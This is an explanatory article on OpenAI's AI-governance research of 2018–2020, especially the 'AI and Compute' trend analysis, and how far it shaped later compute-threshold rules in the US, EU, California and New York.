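# OpenAI's policy research of 2018–2020 and its influence on AI governance

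## What policy research did OpenAI do between 2018 and 2020?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it launched in 2022. Between 2018 and 2020, when it was a small laboratory, its researchers wrote or co-wrote five pieces of work on AI governance, meaning the laws, company practices and shared expectations that shape how people build and use AI. They measured the growth of the computing power behind leading AI systems, forecast how attackers could misuse AI, and released a text-generating model in stages to study its risks. They also analysed why competing companies might neglect safety, and proposed ways for outsiders to check AI companies' claims about themselves. Some laws and company practices of 2026 resemble what they proposed, but it is harder to establish how much of that resemblance comes from their influence.

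### A nonprofit in need of money

In early 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That April, soon after OpenAI published the Charter, Clark (2018) gave the text to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*. In the Charter OpenAI committed itself to working at the cutting edge of AI because it believed policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to provide policy papers. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its ordinary publishing and to make sharing its work on safety, policy and standards more important.

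Cutting-edge systems cost a great deal. OpenAI's rivals often belonged to companies with large cloud computing businesses and did not have to pay market rates for server time, as Fortune (2019) explained. Elon Musk, the biggest early donor, reduced his commitment and left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new arm, OpenAI LP, as a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, anything beyond that went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. The new company had around 100 employees, in three groups: capabilities, safety and policy. Microsoft made a large investment that July. In the same month OpenAI published its paper on how competition can erode safety, so the researchers were describing a race that their employer was raising money to run. (The cap on profits lasted until OpenAI's restructuring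 in 2025.)

### The policy team

Jack Clark led the team, first as strategy and communications director and later as policy director. He had been a technology journalist for about eight years and saw the job as translation. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from February 2019, he said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers, while his colleagues Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell produced many of the underlying ideas. He said technology companies usually send a lobbyist or a former politician to talk to government and leave the engineers at head office, so neither side ends up well informed.

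Askell was a research scientist in ethics and policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell* page, and she led the paper on cooperation. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, was a senior policy advisor from 2018 to 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *Prof. Gillian Hadfield*. Irene Solaiman was the first author of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the fullest account of how OpenAI released its GPT-2 model. Gretchen Krueger shared the lead on the 2020 report about checking companies' claims. O'Keefe (2020) wrote in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* that he had joined in August 2019, three months after finishing law school.

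The work of policy staff and technical staff overlapped. Clark's team wanted people who understood the technology, because its members worked alongside engineers on live projects, such as GPT-2 throughout 2019. Technical staff also produced policy work, including the analysis of computing power by Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, and his colleague Danny Hernandez.

Besides writing papers and running workshops, the team advised colleagues on what to release and lobbied governments. Clark explained most clearly how he expected the work to have an effect when he testified to a congressional subcommittee in April 2018. He wanted AI developers, companies and officials to agree on norms first. He said this would make regulation much easier because the norms could become "templates for law". He also asked Congress to fund more doctoral places in AI and to put one agency in charge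 of measuring AI's progress. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards for the United States.

In June 2019, OpenAI presented its policy views to US government bodies three times. In comments to NIST on June 10, OpenAI (2019) described its policy work as advocacy for an informed, international and government-driven approach to AI policy. It proposed that NIST build an "AI Safety Testbed" with its own computing cluster, a small robotics facility and a suite of safety tests open to everyone. On June 13, Clark testified to the House intelligence committee. In his *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he explained the staged release of GPT-2 and called it a prototype for new norms that OpenAI hoped to spread. On June 26, he presented the computing analysis to the House science committee. In another *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*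 (2019), he reported that the computing used for AI systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years, and asked for the equivalent of a public weather-forecasting service for AI.

### The five works

- 20 February 2018: in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors forecast how attackers could use AI and recommended ways to prepare.
- 16 May 2018: in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez estimated how fast the computing behind the largest AI systems had grown since 2012.
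- 14 February to November 2019: with OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, and it released the larger ones over the following nine months.
- 10 July 2019: Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed why competing AI companies might under-invest in safety and how they could cooperate instead, in a paper that OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarised.
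- April 2020: Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, proposed ten mechanisms to help outsiders test what AI developers claim.

Brundage led the *Malicious Use* report before he worked for OpenAI. Its title page lists him at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Arizona State University, and Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford. In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, Cussins (2018) counted authors from 14 institutions. OpenAI's contributors were Clark, Amodei and Michael Page.

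Brundage was at OpenAI by February 2019, and he brought existing interests with him. His doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019), modelled the supposed "AI arms race" with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. He presented later joint research on collective action problems as a continuation of that modelling. In such problems, all would gain from cooperating, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. The 2020 report was also joint work, and ten of its 59 authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation.

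### Compute, parameters and weights

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that takes some text and predicts the next word. It can write whole paragraphs by doing this repeatedly. It uses a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, a computer works through examples and gradually adjusts those numbers to improve the predictions. The final numbers are called the model's weights. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages.

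A model's parameter count is a rough measure of its size. *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*, published by Weights & Biases, lists four versions of GPT-2: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions tend to write longer and more coherent text, as Clark told the intelligence committee. This makes them more useful, including to propagandists.

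Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a system. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers such as an addition or a multiplication. Because modern training runs take enormous numbers of these, Amodei and Hernandez counted in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second, kept up for a day:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 10²⁰.

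OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI research in 2012, took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its makers had trained it on two graphics chips in under a week. FLOP here measures the total number of operations in a training run. It is often confused with "FLOPS", with a capital S, which usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip. A slow chip running for long enough can reach the same total as a fast one.

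OpenAI initially withheld the weights of the larger GPT-2 models because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run or alter it. Publication is almost impossible to reverse. On the podcast, Brundage pointed out that a trained system is easy to copy, and that this affects how its makers should release it.

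Text generators are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, such as helping a novelist or a spammer. In 2018, Clark told Congress that the AI technology that diagnoses tumours from x-rays can also train systems to surveil or target individuals. He doubted that traditional controls would work on AI, since the capability is software, spreads widely, runs on standard hardware and comes from developers all over the world. The team therefore cared a great deal about publication norms, the shared expectations about what AI research to publish, when, and in what form. If governments could not easily control the technology, the researchers who made it would have to think harder before releasing it.

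### What counts as influence

The 2018 and 2020 reports both recommended red teaming for AI, which means having people attack or misuse a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A company that pays testers to break its new model before launch is doing what the reports advised, but that doesn't prove the reports influenced it. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), by Clark, Page and Amodei, presented red teaming as a practice to borrow from computer security, where it was already established. A security engineer who moved to an AI company could have brought the practice along without having read either report. Others were also recommending it for AI. VentureBeat, covering the 2020 report, noted that Regina Dugan, a former director of the US military research agency DARPA, had called for red teaming to deal with ethical problems in AI.

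Something more than likeness is needed, and four kinds of evidence can supply it.

Explicit citation is the easiest evidence of influence to check. If a statute, an official analysis or a company policy names the work, somebody involved at least knew of it. But a citation is weaker proof than it looks, because officials also cite papers to support decisions they have already made. An author's own citations count for very little. Clark, for example, had co-written the *Malicious Use* report that he recommended to Congress in April 2018.

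Adoption of a specific mechanism is better evidence of influence, especially if the mechanism is unusual. Many people might independently decide to be careful with a new model, but far fewer would independently decide to publish it in several sizes, smallest first, with months in between. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that the AI company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, had explicitly adopted release approaches similar to its own. The detail and timing both suggest influence, though this is OpenAI's account of its own success. Statements of intent don't count as adoption. When the 2020 report came out, OpenAI said it would be "looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future", without specifying which ones or when.

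People can also carry an idea into a new job. Brundage is now executive director of AVERI, a nonprofit that works to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Dr. Miles Brundage*. Third-party auditing, an assessment by an independent body with access to non-public information, was one of the ten mechanisms in the 2020 report, so the connection between the report and AVERI is clear. OpenAI's influence is less clear, because Brundage was leading large collaborations on AI policy at Oxford before he joined the company and might well have come to auditing through that work.

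The remaining question is whether the government or company would probably have done the same thing without OpenAI's work. No document settles this, but the answer can weaken an otherwise well-supported claim of influence. One sign is whether other people were proposing the same thing at the same time. For the 2020 report, some were. VentureBeat also mentioned a team, led mainly by Google researchers, that had released its own framework for holding AI developers to account from inside their organisations. Another sign is whether the government or company had its own reasons to act, such as a scandal, a lawsuit or a rival's example. If it did, it may have cited OpenAI's work only because the paper was available when it made the decision.

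## What did "AI and Compute" measure, and did its trend hold?

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Other researchers later found roughly the same rate for those years, but the trend did not last. The largest run of 2020 used only slightly more compute than the largest of 2017. Growth then sped up again but has stayed below the earlier rate. If the 3.4-month trend had continued to December 2026, the largest run would have used more than a million times as much compute as the largest one known today.

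### What they counted

Amodei and Hernandez thought three things drove progress in AI: better algorithms, more data and more compute. Only compute was easy to measure. Their OpenAI analysis, "AI and Compute", tracked the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they expected it to correlate best with how powerful the best models were. A company with a huge data centre could not necessarily use all of it on one model, since training is hard to split across many chips.

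"AI and Compute" charts 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017. To qualify, a result had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and come with enough published detail to estimate that compute. The paper applied these rules loosely. It includes DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute. The point for Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that automated the design of neural networks, covers 12,800 separate networks rather than one model.

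"AI and Compute" also listed important results that had needed little compute and did not affect the trend. One was the June 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most language models since. Its model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, only about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet.

### Two ways to estimate compute

Few researchers published the compute they had used, so Amodei and Hernandez had to work it out. Where they could, they counted the operations in the network. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times. Each image took 0.75 billion "add-multiplies", pairs of one multiplication and one addition:

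1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion add-multiplies × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The 2 is there because each add-multiply is two FLOP. The 3 covers computing the network's answer and then working backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much work as computing the answer. "AI and Compute" gives the total as 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably calculated from less rounded numbers.

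Their other method needs only the hardware and the training time. For AlexNet that meant two graphics chips (GPUs) running for five to six days. Each chip could do at most 0.00158 petaflop/s, but chips rarely run at full speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed a utilisation of 33%, based on their own experience:

2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

Amodei and Hernandez rounded along the way and reported 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which is within 10% of the estimate from counting operations. The two methods agreed less well for Neural Architecture Search, where they gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. For Google's translation system, Amodei and Hernandez had only the hardware method, and they had to guess how much more training the production version had received than the research version. They chose the geometric midpoint between 10 and 100 times, or about 32.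 In most cases they checked their figures with the researchers who had built the systems, and they aimed to be within a factor of two or three.

### Eighteen doublings

A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings (2¹⁸ is 262,144), which take about 62 months at 3.4 months each. That is close to the five years between AlexNet in autumn 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Amodei and Hernandez estimated the 3.4 months by fitting a line through all 15 systems, so the match with the two endpoints is a reasonable check.

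The first version of the post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, although the chart's caption gave 3.43, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded the next day. The later version also changed the comparison with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. It replaced a doubling time of 18 months, which would have given 12-fold growth over the period, with one of two years, which gives 7-fold growth.

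Threefold errors in the compute estimates affect the doubling time little, and much less than the choice of systems and dates does. If AlexNet's figure was three times too low and AlphaGo Zero's three times too high, the true growth would be about 33,000-fold and the doubling time 4.1 months. Errors in the opposite directions would make the doubling time 2.9 months.

Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four periods by the hardware that researchers had:

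- Before 2012, few people used GPUs for machine learning, so any of the results on the chart would have been difficult to achieve.
- From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.
- From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Adding more chips brought diminishing returns.
- From 2016 to 2017, new training methods, specialised chips and faster connections between chips let researchers spread the work much more widely.

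Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. By 2018, the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars to buy.

In November 2019 four OpenAI staff, Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, extended the data back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. They found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. They aimed only to get these older figures to the right order of magnitude. The data showed little sign of the "AI winters", the periods when funding and enthusiasm collapsed. They also suggested that governments consider more funding for academic AI research, which was becoming expensive.

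### Early doubts

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the growth in compute could continue before it became too expensive. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company might spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project, and would reach that limit in five to six years. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years.

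(Carey's conversion has a small slip. He treated 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year, which makes his dates three to six months too late.)

Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, and he stressed that it could end sooner. OpenAI was more confident. Brockman, then its chief technology officer, had just told a House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware, a prediction Carey called bold.

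Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that fast growth in compute, which many took to mean that very capable AI was closer than they had thought, could equally mean that it was further away. If AI projects had been using far more compute than anyone realised, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than people had thought, and the growth was also less sustainable. In other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign for future progress.

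He also questioned the selection of the 15 systems, which represent only the best-funded projects. If progress depends on what the single richest team can do, they are the right systems to look at, but if it depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, they imply little about the future.

*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, disputed Garfinkel's pessimism. His argument assumes that people already knew how capable AI systems were. If they had been underestimating those systems, the extra compute might have improved them more than it seemed to. The poster still thought Garfinkel was probably right that the default should be to think less of the algorithms.

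### What happened to the trend

The trend broke much earlier than Carey's limits required. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 calculation by Lyzhov that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The 3.4-month trend would have multiplied compute by more than 500 between October 2017 and May 2020, when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. Money can hardly have been the obstacle, because a run of that size cost nowhere near $20 billion.

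Sevilla and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Where a paper did not give its training compute, they used the two methods from Amodei and Hernandez's appendix. They found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also thought a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, because big companies had begun to spend far more on training. Compute in that group doubled about every ten months. They were not confident that the two groups were distinct, and they warned that they had few large models to study.

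When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at September 2012 to December 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 systems, close to the 3.4 months in "AI and Compute". So Amodei and Hernandez had not miscounted. But their series began with ordinary research projects and ended with DeepMind's game-playing systems, which used exceptionally large amounts of compute. A few very high points at the end of a series make the fitted line steeper, which helps explain the short doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues advised against fitting trends to record-breaking systems because outliers are likely to dominate.

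The most recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that Jaime Sevilla co-founded. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which it updated on 5 November 2026, it estimated that training compute for the leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The estimates differ in what they cover:

| Source | Years | Sample | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
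| OpenAI, original analysis | 2012–2017 | 15 well-known, mostly compute-heavy systems | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI, addendum | 1959–2012 | 10 older papers | about 2 years |
| Lyzhov, as reported by Sevilla and colleagues | 2018–2020 | OpenAI's systems plus 7 newer ones | more than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 systems | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 72 systems | 5.7 months |
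| Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems | 2015–2022 | 16 systems | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | since 2020 | language models among the five largest at release | 5.2 months |

A doubling time of 5.2 months gives fivefold growth a year, compared with more than elevenfold for a doubling time of 3.4 months.

### The trend extended to 2026

Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero was 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. From October 2017 to December 2026 is 110 months, which leaves room for about 32 more doublings:

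1.6 × 10²³ FLOP × 2^(110 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 9 × 10³² FLOP

Nobody could carry out such a run. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, as Amodei and Hernandez's hardware method assumes, the data centre would need more than 50,000 years to finish.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extended trend is nearly two million times higher. A fairer comparison uses the trend's value in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, but that is still about 55,000 times too high. Brockman's five-year forecast also failed early. At 3.4 months per doubling, the largest run would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2020, but Epoch AI estimates that the first model to do so was Grok-3, in February 2025.

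Compute for the largest known training run grew roughly 2,000-fold in the 62 months between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compared with 300,000-fold in the 62 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend and that past growth could not show how long it would last. They did not forecast anything like 10³³ FLOP, but said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term. Their broader expectation, that companies would pay for much larger training runs if they had enough economic incentive, has held up well.

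AI companies do not always publish their compute, so there may be larger runs than Grok 4's. Brockman said GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Estimating that run's compute from its hardware would also require its length and the GPUs' utilisation. But even a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times Grok 4's, would fall short of the trend by a factor of almost 90,000.

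Epoch AI warned that overall growth might slow further after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer and companies don't add chips faster. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018.

The measure has also become less informative. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included, which a count of the final training run leaves out.

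### Doing more with less compute

Two years after "AI and Compute", Hernandez studied algorithmic progress, one of the inputs that he and Amodei had called difficult to track. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) asked how much compute researchers needed to reach the same result as algorithms improved. Their fixed target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. They trained public versions of newer networks until they matched that score, then calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data.

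By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It took 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months for seven years. Moore's law would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper over that period.

The 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's makers had stopped after 62 of its 90 training passes, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown changed how the size of the adjustments shrank during training, which often raised the measured gains by a factor of two to four. Choosing a different accuracy target mattered less than they had feared. When the target was the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network, the halving time was 17 months.

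Progress was faster on other tasks. In translation, the compute needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold in three years. It fell 8-fold in a year for Go and 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota, but in each case a single research group did most of the work. Hernandez and Brown studied only a few tasks, all of which had attracted heavy investment and seen clear progress, and they did not know how far the results would generalise. They suspected that they were underestimating progress overall, because their method measures only the gains made after somebody first achieves a result and misses the progress that made the result possible.

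They then combined the two studies. If the largest experiments used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and efficiency gains let each operation achieve 25 times as much, "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper, but it suggests one reason why AI kept improving after 2018, contrary to Garfinkel's pessimistic reading, even though compute grew more slowly than before.

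Current estimates of efficiency often measure the price of using a model rather than the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. These figures are not directly comparable with the 44-fold gain, because prices also reflect cheaper chips, better use of them and competition between sellers. Hernandez and Brown counted operations instead of dollars for this reason.

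A recent disclosure from Anthropic is closer to what "AI and Compute" measured. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and a reply in the same discussion on the forum LessWrong. The strongest models may have used more. Still, by 2026 a company could train a leading model with a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4 a year earlier, which complicates any law that uses training compute to decide which models to regulate.

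## Did "AI and Compute" lead governments to regulate by computing power?

"AI and Compute" did not directly lead governments to regulate by computing power. Several governments have adopted compute thresholds, which place duties on any developer whose training run exceeds a set amount of compute, but Amodei and Hernandez never proposed one. Many people, some of them at OpenAI, developed the idea over the next five years. The clearest trace of "AI and Compute" in regulation is a method of counting operations, which the European Commission now offers to companies. It is much harder to tell how far the analysis helped make thresholds seem like a good idea.

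### What OpenAI asked for

Amodei and Hernandez ended by urging people to start addressing safety and malicious use at once, because AI might quickly become much more capable. The 2019 addendum contained one request to governments, for the academic funding that OpenAI had already asked Congress to provide.

The United States and Britain later each set up an "AI Research Resource" to give academics and others outside the big companies access to computing power (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). These programmes are closer to OpenAI's request than any threshold is. But Stanford University led the campaign for the American programme, and professors would have known without OpenAI that their budgets were too small.

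### From a measurement to a policy tool

The idea of governing AI through its hardware predates "AI and Compute" by a few months. In February 2018, the *Malicious Use* report suggested monitoring AI-relevant resources. In March, Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers on AI usually discussed only the amount of computing power. He thought it mattered more that chip production is centralised, easy to monitor and hard to hide, while software and data spread freely. Governments could therefore use hardware as a "tangible point of control", through export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chipmakers and technical standards. He warned that this might not last, because new training methods could reduce the need for compute.

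Academic groups took up the subject. At Georgetown University, Saif Khan mapped the supply chain for AI chips in 2020 and 2021. His colleague Ben Buchanan described AI in 2020 as a "triad" of data, algorithms and compute, the same three factors Amodei and Hernandez had named. Buchanan later became the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. At Oxford, Allan Dafoe's group, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI, trained or employed many of the people who later wrote about compute thresholds.

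OpenAI's next contribution came from its technical staff. Amodei and Hernandez had written that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and eight co-authors measured the effect in language models and called the results scaling laws. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell smoothly as compute increased:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

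With that exponent, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Later researchers corrected the shape of the laws but still found strong returns to scale. For a regulator, this link between compute and performance mattered more than the growth trend, because fast growth in compute is a reason to regulate by compute only if compute also helps predict what a model can do.

The people who built most openly on "AI and Compute" were outside OpenAI. Lennart Heim updated OpenAI's trend during a summer fellowship for *Transformative AI and Compute* (lennart, 2021) and found a doubling time of 6.2 months. He went on to argue that compute was governable because it needs physical space and a lot of energy, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. He then joined a larger study by Sevilla and colleagues, who thought their findings mattered for "compute governance". In Epoch AI's *Please Report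 Your Compute*, some of the same researchers asked others in the field to publish their compute figures, partly to give regulators a "tangible lever".

Sastry, Heim and 17 co-authors brought these arguments together in February 2024. They thought that compute had four properties that made it easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent:

- Detectability: training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before cooling.
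- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do this with an algorithm after its publication.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.
- Concentrated supply: a single company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few others dominate their design and the machines that print them.

Governments could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer resources towards beneficial projects, or to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these uses were desirable. They also warned that compute governance could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

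Five of the 19 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation: Sastry, Brundage, O'Keefe, Richard Ngo and Sarah Shoker. Sastry had also co-written the 2019 addendum to "AI and Compute", so at least one person worked on both that research and the best-known paper on compute governance. The paper cites Amodei and Hernandez, but only for the history of how graphics chips made deep learning possible. It also came out too late to explain the first thresholds, since President Biden had signed his executive order in October 2023 and the EU's lawmakers had reached their final agreement on the AI Act that December.

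### What the thresholds require

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security measures and red-teaming results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
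| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | For large developers: publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | Start date of 1 January 2027 |

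The executive order was mainly a way for the government to find out what companies were doing. Before it, the government usually learned of a new model when the public did. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, so the threshold was aimed at future systems. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity.

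The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, start at that level.

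California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but mostly requires disclosure.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, shows how a company can tell which side of a line it is on. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads. The Commission's guidelines give a formula for models of this type:

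6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 6 is the product of the same 2 and 3 that Amodei and Hernandez used for AlexNet, since each parameter takes part in about one add-multiply per token. Meta can check the answer against its hardware. It reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which can do 989 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation of around 40%:

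(3.084 × 10⁷ hours × 3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimates differ by about 16%, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. By either estimate, Llama 3.1 is well above the European threshold and below the American thresholds.

Real cases can be harder, because the EU counts all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities before release. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is public. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't count.

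### Where the links are documented

The two formulas can be traced back to OpenAI. In Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and four others explained how to estimate compute from a model's design or from its hardware, and said their guide was "largely based on" OpenAI's "AI and Compute". In 2025 Sevilla, Heim and two colleagues wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study recommended the same two methods and listed the Epoch guide among its references. The European Commission (2025) then said that its experts' work had informed the guidelines.

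The link between "AI and Compute" and regulation is therefore real, but what was passed on was a method of arithmetic. Any competent engineer would estimate a training run the same way, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Erben and colleagues did not cite "AI and Compute", and the Commission cited OpenAI only once in explaining its formulas, in a footnote referring to Kaplan's scaling laws. OpenAI's growth trend had also been dropped by then. To show how fast compute was growing, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) used a doubling time of about six months from Epoch's data, not OpenAI's 3.4 months.

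The arrival of ChatGPT and similar models was a more immediate cause of the decision to have a European threshold. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers had built the Act around the uses of AI systems and added separate rules for general-purpose models after these models appeared midway through the legislative process. Erben and colleagues thought lawmakers probably chose 10²⁵ to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. Lawmakers could have made that choice without the 2018 trend line in "AI and Compute".

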